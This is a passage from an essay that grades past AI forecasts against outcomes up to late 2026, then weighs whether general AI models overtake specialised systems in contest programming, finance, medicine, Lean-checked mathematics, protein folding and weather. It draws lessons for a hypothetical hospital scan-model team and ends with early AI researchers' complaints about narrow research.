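Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were bad at forecasting AI progress. Four such results together are stronger evidence, but they weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all of them.

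These forecasters were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about others. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually were.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. This gives some support to the trend-based AI forecasts, although many questions were about things that change slowly, which are easier for such a rule to predict.

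### The LEAP panel and Benjamin Todd's scorecard

The same institute's LEAP panel has been forecasting AI since 2025, and Benjamin Todd joined it that August. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with results up to October 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems.

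| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
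| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The median expert had expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2030, but AI passed that score five years early. Todd was less pessimistic than most of the panel but still badly wrong about mathematics. He had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, in 2030. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. AI Impacts' respondents had expected such a result around 2054.

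Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score can look stuck for a long time before rising quickly.

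Todd has a stake in finding that almost everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He is also generous to the heads of AI companies. He calls them only a little too optimistic because things they expected in six months took six to eighteen, but eighteen months is three times as long as they expected. However, the main numbers come from forecasts that he and other panellists registered before the results were known, and he includes one of his own that may turn out too high, a median of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

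### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Their timelines were much shorter, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their forecasts were too low for computer use and cybersecurity, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the score Todd later predicted for the end of 2026.

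Even these respondents badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

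The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is a more detailed test, because it described what AI would be doing in each part of 2025 and 2026. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, events that take 20 months in the scenario would take about 31 months in reality. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

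The 65% figure depends partly on how the forecasters calculated it. Averaging their individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, so they gave each category equal weight instead. For time horizons, the result was 104% when they compared METR's measurements with a typical run of their 2025 model, but 66% when they used the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

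By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's planned speed. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027. At the estimated pace, counted from April 2025, the takeover would begin between about March and October 2027. This calculation assumes the same pace throughout, but nobody has been able to grade the part of the scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself.

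Naam counts OpenAI's short time horizons on everyday work as evidence against the scenario. Todd points out that revenue, however, has exceeded the scenario's forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Predictions that were too fast

In early 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year, judged this false "in the relevant sense". Readers disagreed about what the relevant sense was. In jessicata's view, AI's share of the code that large technology companies adopt was below 90%. That measure makes more sense than counting every line written anywhere, which would be meaningless because a simple script can generate millions of lines. One reader linked to an assessment that the claim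 wasn't true even of lines of code at Anthropic.

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata rated that mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast hard to judge. During 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". In January 2026 he expected AGI by the end of the year, so for three years in a row his deadline was about a year away.

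jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. One person expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and the best model scored 37.2%. Gary Marcus was right that no system would complete more than four of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2025.

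These results seem to contradict Todd's, but the forecasts came from different sorts of people. LEAP puts the same questions to everyone on its panel, including people who expect very little progress. jessicata acknowledges that notable public predictions come mostly from people who expect dramatic progress, as they did in the older collections. The same bias affects *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by the AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that collects the "loudest" predictions. It had settled five of them and found four wrong. The correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

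### Hinton and the radiologists

The forecast most similar to the argument about narrow research is one of the four that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years.

The AI Forecast Ledger gives figures from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of medical imaging. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. In February 2025 the institute projected that the supply would grow another 25.7% between 2023 and 2055, and that the shortage would continue. The 2023 count is the latest, so it can't show how the AI of 2025 and 2026 has affected the profession, and the projection is also a forecast. But Hinton's five years ended in 2021, when hospitals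 clearly still needed radiologists.

Hinton predicted what AI could do and advised people on what to do, and the headcount tests only the advice. The Ledger would have counted him right only if AI had displaced radiologists, which isn't quite what he predicted. AI might have become better than radiologists at reading many scans without reducing the number of jobs, because radiologists also help decide which scan a patient needs, discuss difficult cases with other doctors, carry out procedures such as biopsies, and take responsibility when something goes wrong.

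Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI starts doing half of that reading, which frees a quarter of the working day. If cheaper and faster readings lead doctors to order a third more scans, and the rest of the work grows in proportion, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Employment would not fall very far unless AI did nearly all of the job or demand stopped growing.

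If medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the damage would also have taken a long time to undo. In the United States, a new doctor needs about five more years of training to become a radiologist. If 1,000 people normally start each year, five years without new trainees would have meant 5,000 fewer radiologists, or about 14% of the 2023 workforce. The shortfall would have begun in 2021, just as people discovered that Hinton was wrong. If training had restarted that year, the first new radiologists would have been ready in about 2026.

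The claim that narrower AI research is a poor use of effort follows the same reasoning as the radiology forecast, that people should stop investing in work AI will soon do well enough. The radiology case shows that even someone who understands AI extremely well can give bad advice by assuming that AI will replace people once it is better at their task. It also suggests caution about stopping work that takes years to restart. If the scan group breaks up, its members will find other jobs, and the hospital may never assemble such a team again.

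But radiologists kept their jobs partly because they do things a scan model doesn't, such as comforting patients and accepting legal responsibility. Hinton compared a machine with a doctor, whereas the scan group's model would compete with another machine. The hospital would have to test a replacement and get it approved, but switching programs would still be far easier than replacing a department of doctors. The growing number of radiologists is therefore no evidence that hospitals will keep using specialised models once general systems read the same scans better. If anything, Hinton's prediction was a reason to fund projects like the scan group's, because specialised image models were the obvious candidates for doing what he described.

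It is also only one case, and people remember it because the advice was so blunt and so wrong. By contrast, the language researchers who lost their topics to ChatGPT had no famous warning, and some of them would have welcomed one.

### Scores, spending and jobs

People often say that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how soon it would affect work. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly thinks those who said AI would improve very quickly have clearly been right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

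Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in Steinhardt's first contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP, mainly in mathematics, code and language. This pattern was much weaker in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents already expected fast progress and guessed too low on some tests and too high on another. In 2016, researchers were too optimistic about games and robots. Coefficient Giving (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

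Forecasters underestimated AI revenue in both the AI Digest and LEAP surveys, and they also underestimated how many work tasks people would do with AI's help. The forecasts that expected change much too soon, such as Hinton's and the one about Manus, were about AI replacing people. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment or GDP by now.

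So the record better supports the view that people have adopted and paid for AI faster than forecasters expected, but that AI has not replaced many workers. A company can double its spending on AI because every employee finds it useful, and still keep all of them. The AI Digest respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did, perhaps because few people had lost a job to AI.

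Marcus takes a very different view of the record in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoting with approval another writer's claim that the predictions of people worried about AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". That writer mainly meant predictions about how governments and companies would behave. The claim is false for predictions about AI's abilities, since Yudkowsky won his Olympiad bet and *AI 2027* has done better than most of the panels. Marcus himself called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction that AI would soon become very good at mathematics "pure fantasy".

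### What this means for AGI dates

The record of forecasts since 2016 gives some support for moving experts' dates for AGI earlier, but not by any particular amount. LEAP's experts expected progress on a programming test to come five years later than it did. This doesn't prove that their date for AGI is also too late.

People who are good at short-range forecasts don't agree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.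 Eli Lifland thinks the scores are fairly good evidence of progress towards human-level AI, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away.

A surprising score can also change a forecaster's mind in either direction. Someone who thought only a human-level AI could win an Olympiad gold medal, and then saw a language model do it, might decide human-level AI is very close. Or they might decide Olympiad problems need less general intelligence than they thought, as researchers eventually concluded about chess.

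Researchers were too optimistic about robotics in 2016, so the forecasting record supports an earlier date for AI that can do desk work, such as TED-AI, more strongly than an earlier date for HLMI, which includes physical tasks. It offers little support for an earlier date for AI having replaced most workers.

Some people already consider certain AGI forecasts wrong, although none of the predicted dates has been settled. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when companies would be able to afford it, and got a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions have held up well but treats the date as about twenty years too late. That conclusion is based on newer forecasts, which will turn out to be wrong if AGI arrives in 2052.

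Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews the essay's eight main predictions. It rates three as on track and four as still open or too early to grade. It rates the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong.

The next important forecast to come due is Anthropic's. In 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the forecast more precisely and gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true. Without an agreed definition, Anthropic and its critics could disagree next spring about whether the same system fulfills the forecast.

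The 2022 tournament avoided that problem in one question by making Nick Bostrom the judge. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The question will have a definite answer, but people who disagree with Bostrom about what counts as AGI will have no reason to accept it.

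## Whether general systems overtake specialised ones

A general system could overtake the scan group's model well before reaching human level, so fields where general and specialised systems have already competed are better evidence about the replacement premise than any forecast of when AGI will arrive. General models have overtaken specialised ones at many tasks involving text, code and mathematics, but specialised models remain the standard tools for predicting protein shapes and the weather, where the data are measurements.

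### Programming contests

In 2024 OpenAI built o1-ioi, a system for one event, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students write programs to solve six hard problems. OpenAI took o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it further on programming. Engineers then designed a contest strategy by hand, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs and ranked the groups. It then submitted 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

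It scored 213 points out of 600 in the live contest, about the middle of the field. Picking the 50 programs at random would have scored 156, so the hand-built selection added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later ran its next general model, o3, on the same six problems without a strategy designed for the contest. Engineers collected about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. These scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In training, o3 had also learned something similar to part of the engineers' strategy. It often wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, then checked its fast program's outputs against the slow one's.

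Specialising o1 to make o1-ioi raised its rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 2,214, but o3 reached 2,724 without o1-ioi's hand-built strategy. The advantage from specialising therefore lasted one generation of models. The comparison doesn't show that general training is better value for money, because o3 had more training than o1-ioi and OpenAI tested it after the contest. The result is consistent with Sutton's argument about computation overtaking built-in expertise.

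Two years later a specialised system was setting records again. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, adapted Nvidia's general Nemotron models to contest programming. The adapted system writes up to 200 programs at a time, submits ten that differ as much as possible, and uses the judges' scores to improve the next batch. A version built for IOI 2026 scored 535 points under the contestants' time limits; the best human scored 498. The researchers ran the system themselves, so the score is unofficial.

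Their single-attempt results on the 2025 problems show how much of this came from specialised training. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step, and using more of them takes more computation.

| Model | Type | Share of IOI 2025 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General, 3 billion active parameters | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | The same model, specialised | 48.5% |
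| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General, 55 billion active parameters | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | The same model, specialised | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Specialised training more than doubled the small model's score but added only about five points to the large one's. GLM 5.2, a better general model, beat both specialised models, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the worked solutions that Ficek and colleagues used to train them. The order differed on LiveCodeBench Pro, where Ultra-CC beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Still, a group that specialises last year's general model can easily end up behind this year's general model.

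The small model's result is more favourable to specialisation. After training, it beat a general model with 18 times as many active parameters. Specialising can therefore be a worthwhile way to get good results from a small model, even when they aren't the best available.

### Finance and medicine

A general model also overtook Bloomberg's specialised language model. BloombergGPT, announced in March 2023, had 50 billion parameters and was trained on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tried GPT-4 on some of the same tasks. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions about figures in company reports, while BloombergGPT answered about 43%. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out names in financial documents. Bloomberg had much more financial text than most companies could collect, but GPT-4 was still the stronger model.

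In late 2025, Vishwanath and colleagues compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two commercial assistants for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on the 1,000 test items, some of which came from medical exams while others tested whether answers matched what clinicians wanted. This gives companies that sell medical chatbots reason for concern, but both assistants are designed mainly for looking up evidence, which exam questions don't test very well.

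Images were harder for general models. In Radiology's Last Exam, a 2025 test with 50 difficult cases, qualified radiologists got 83% right and GPT-5 got 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% when it came out a couple of months later. Both models are old now, and the test compared them with doctors, not specialised scan models. The scan group would learn more by testing the best current general model on the group's own images for an afternoon.

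### From the Mathematical Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants get nine hours in total. In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 on the new problems, working in ordinary English within the time limit. Google had given its model some extra mathematical training, so it wasn't fully general. A timeline kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops the proof-checking language Lean, dates the Nature paper on DeepMind's 2024 result to November 2025, four months after the general models had beaten that score.

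Researchers had changed their methods too. In a July 2025 discussion on the Lean community forum, Justin Asher explained that groups used to generate large amounts of Lean code and train a system on it by search, much as DeepMind had done for Go. Now they were teaching language models to write Lean.

Lean matters a great deal to the results of 2026. In Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes an argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug. Even a perfect kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this is the statement mathematicians care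 about and that nobody has already proved it.

The second problem, originality, came up in August 2026, when OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found all ten results for about $2,000 worth of computation, and each had a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but they were less original than OpenAI had suggested.

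#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

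According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Lean proof gives mathematicians good reason to believe the result, but they still had to study the formal statement and the proof's meaning. The agents also had a lot of help from specialists. Quanta reports that OpenAI and a rival team both relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had developed a way to build a solution from infinitely many layers, and by 2023 they had used it on the related Euler equations with a messier outside force. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, so few people could have afforded to repeat it.

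#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for each group. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, which took far fewer resources than the Navier–Stokes effort.

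Mathematicians can rely much less on these results as a group. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof soon after the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, so some counts give 719 papers instead of 722. It also revised 14 others. *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (Fakti.bg) reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI released about half the results without full verification. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted didn't endorse the findings. The three withdrawals reflect only the errors found by then, so their small number doesn't show that the remaining papers are correct.

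#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The October manuscripts included a weaker version of it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version that a person could read.

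The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, announced that they had checked both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof. They had run several independent checkers on a copy that couldn't execute hidden code, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. Citing this log, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption added to make the problem easier. A few further checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the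 completed ones had found no errors.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for most of its October results. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it. By early December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields Medal winner James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. The proof has since been shortened. Zvi says Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, while Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) credits a team of mathematicians.

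Alpöge's expertise still mattered. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics, and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude then worked out a crucial part of the argument, including some mathematics that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered. Neither the general model nor the specialist is known to have done this alone. On the same day, mathematicians learned of a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, but his draft was incomplete.

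### Why a reliable checker helps so much

General models have gone far beyond AlphaProof in mathematics, but that doesn't mean they will overtake specialised systems in radiology. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

This is worth taking seriously partly because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. If an AI has only a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 500 of them give it a better than 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof, which Lean will identify. An AI that reads a scan correctly 1% of the time is useless however often it tries, because nothing in the scan shows which answer is right. To find out, doctors may have to wait weeks for a biopsy, or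 years to see what happens to the patient.

A checker also helps with training, since a developer can reward a model for every program that passes its tests or every proof that Lean accepts. Radiology has no check as quick or cheap. A hospital can use old scans with known outcomes, but their number is limited, so whoever holds those outcomes, possibly the hospital, has the advantage.

### Proteins, weather and other measurements

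AlphaFold, the usual example of a specialised system that succeeded, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version in CASP, a contest in which researchers predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the measurements. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures. The company has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and a 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, also handles DNA and small molecules such as drugs.

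Weather models have done nearly as well. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather records. In 2023 DeepMind reported that GraphCast had beaten the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, while Nemotron-3-Ultra, the larger of Nvidia's general models, has 550 billion in total, about 15,000 times as many.

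These results leave the question partly open, because AlphaFold and GraphCast beat older specialised methods, not general AI models. Asking a chatbot for a protein's shape or tomorrow's air pressure over the Atlantic isn't a fair test, because chatbots learn mostly from text and have to answer in words. A future general model might also learn from protein structures and weather records and do both jobs well. For now, the companies that would have to build such a model have found it easier to train separate ones. In 2025, DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes to DNA, even though Hassabis expected AGI fairly soon.

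Goldfeder and colleagues expect this to continue. They compare AI models to species and companies, and argue that competition eliminates those that are too costly or unreliable at the jobs that matter. That seems right about cost, but Bloomberg's model was specialised and lost anyway. Financial reports are full of ordinary language and arithmetic, which a general model learns from other text. A record of air pressure at 37 altitudes has much less in common with material on the web.

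Scans are measurements, but they look like pictures, and hospitals store them with written reports that a language model can learn from. A general model might therefore take longer to overtake the scan group than GPT-4 took to overtake BloombergGPT, but less time than it would take to overtake GraphCast.

Some narrow systems remain useful because they are faster and cheaper, even if a general one is more capable. A free chess engine runs on an ordinary phone and finds a strong move in moments. A self-driving car has to brake within a fraction of a second, perhaps where there is no phone signal, so it can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre. But a company could use a large general model to help train the small one in the car, so small models may be needed long after people are no longer needed to design them.

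A low price per use also isn't enough by itself. Suppose a general system costs 50 cents per scan and the group's model, which is equally accurate, costs one cent. A hospital with 100,000 scans a year would save $49,000 by using the group's model, which probably wouldn't pay for the engineer who maintains it. If twenty such hospitals shared the model, they would save $980,000 a year, easily enough to pay the engineer.

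### General agents that use narrow tools

General systems can sometimes use specialised ones rather than replace them. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which several copies of a general language model planned the design of nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus. These agents chose a version of AlphaFold and two other specialised programs, and used them to design 92 candidates against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Two looked promising in laboratory tests. A better language model would probably have planned the work better, but it would still have needed some way to predict the proteins' shapes.

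Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is an even clearer case. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that Claude did this in 11 days in 2026, working largely on its own and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code. It also relied on Mathlib, which mathematicians had spent years building, and on a specialised platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build Prove2Me, says the platform made the proof possible. Prove2Me arranges statements in a tree, records which ones depend on which, and lets many agents work on different branches at once.

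DAPLab has an obvious reason to credit its own platform, and a later Claude might be able to write a replacement in a day. Lean would be harder to replace. Claude could write another proof checker, but mathematicians would have no reason to trust it until they had examined it themselves. They trust Lean because its kernel is small and many people have tested it.

This helps explain why o3 didn't need o1-ioi's contest strategy but the nanobody agents needed AlphaFold. The strategy was a way to use abilities the model already had, so more training could teach the model to do something similar. AlphaFold contains information from thousands of laboratory measurements that the language model never learned. A narrow tool is most likely to remain useful if it gives a general agent data or a guarantee that more reasoning can't provide.

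Even if the tool survives, the people who made it may not benefit. An agent could use the scan group's model thousands of times a day without anyone at the hospital knowing or paying. It could also compare five models of this kind and use only the best, in which case another narrow model would have overtaken those of the other four groups.

### Which parts of the work last longest

Hand-built strategies seem to go out of date first. OpenAI's contest strategy was obsolete within about half a year. Ficek and colleagues had to build a new one for the models of 2026 and will probably have to again. Trained models last somewhat longer, especially if they are cheap to run or do something general models can't, but BloombergGPT fell behind within months.

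A test can stay useful for decades if somebody keeps adding new questions. CASP has run since 1994 because laboratories keep measuring new proteins, and the IOI sets new problems every year. A fixed list of questions stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right or the answers turn up in their training data. The scan group could hold back each year's new cases to test whatever system the hospital wanted to buy, which would be useful even if the group's own model came last.

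Data and instruments last longest. The Protein Data Bank, where AlphaFold's developers got their structures, opened in 1971 and has outlasted nearly every method for predicting a protein's shape. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 programming problems with tests and solutions, and used them to train first a small model and then a much larger one. Each year, the scan group could likewise retrain the best general model it can get on its own images. It would need to keep collecting images, because those from an old machine become less useful when the hospital buys a new one. It would also need to record what eventually happened to each patient, since a diagnosis copied from an old report may repeat the doctor's mistake.

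## Whether narrow research helps to build general AI

The scan group's images may stay useful for decades, but several of AI's founders would have said its work wasn't helping to build human-level AI. They complained that specialised systems, however good, don't lead to general ones. Their claim about where effort is better used doesn't depend on human-level AI being close, and at least one of them thought it could be centuries away.

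### The founders' complaint

John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, recalled in slides for a talk that all the early researchers had aimed at human-level AI, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals came along in the 1970s (McCarthy, 2004). He doubted that much research with a short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI, and noted that the researchers didn't claim it was. He thought human-level AI might take five years or 500.

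McCarthy objected that engineers who set up a narrow problem decide in advance which facts matter. He thought a human-level machine would have to decide that for itself. His *From Here to Human-Level AI* gives the example of an exam question that asks how to find a building's height with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, but the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. The scan group decides which facts matter when it builds a model that takes in an image and returns a diagnosis, so the model cannot detect that the image belongs to the wrong patient.

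Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He called this the employment test in his 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of 22 jobs, which includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of them. He answered that human-level AI must be able to do all these jobs, since humans do.

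Nilsson wanted a general-purpose system that people could teach, according to the abstract quoted by Adams, Arel and colleagues in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The test sampled jobs from a list of more than 1,500, and engineers who built a separate system for each job would still have nothing that could learn another. But in *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson predicted that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. That is roughly what happened thirty years later, when language-model agents used AlphaFold to design nanobodies.

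Marvin Minsky, whose own optimistic predictions of when AI would arrive had been wrong, was harsher. Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003) quotes him as saying that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" and that graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing robots. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that he blamed the lack of robots able to go in and fix the Fukushima reactors after that year's nuclear accident on researchers who were excited about robots playing basketball and weren't making them smarter. He wanted more work on common sense. In an interview with Discover, he guessed that people solve problems by searching perhaps 50 million remembered anecdotes for the few that seem relevant, and said he knew of only three or four researchers studying this.

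By then some younger researchers had begun holding their own meetings under the name AGI. Adams and colleagues, including Ben Goertzel, one of the movement's organisers, met at the University of Tennessee in 2009 to plan a route to AGI. They thought the field had largely settled for narrow systems. One of their examples was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which Adams and colleagues compare to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task. They proposed instead to take machines through the stages of a child's development, starting with an infant's skills at seeing, reaching and grasping.

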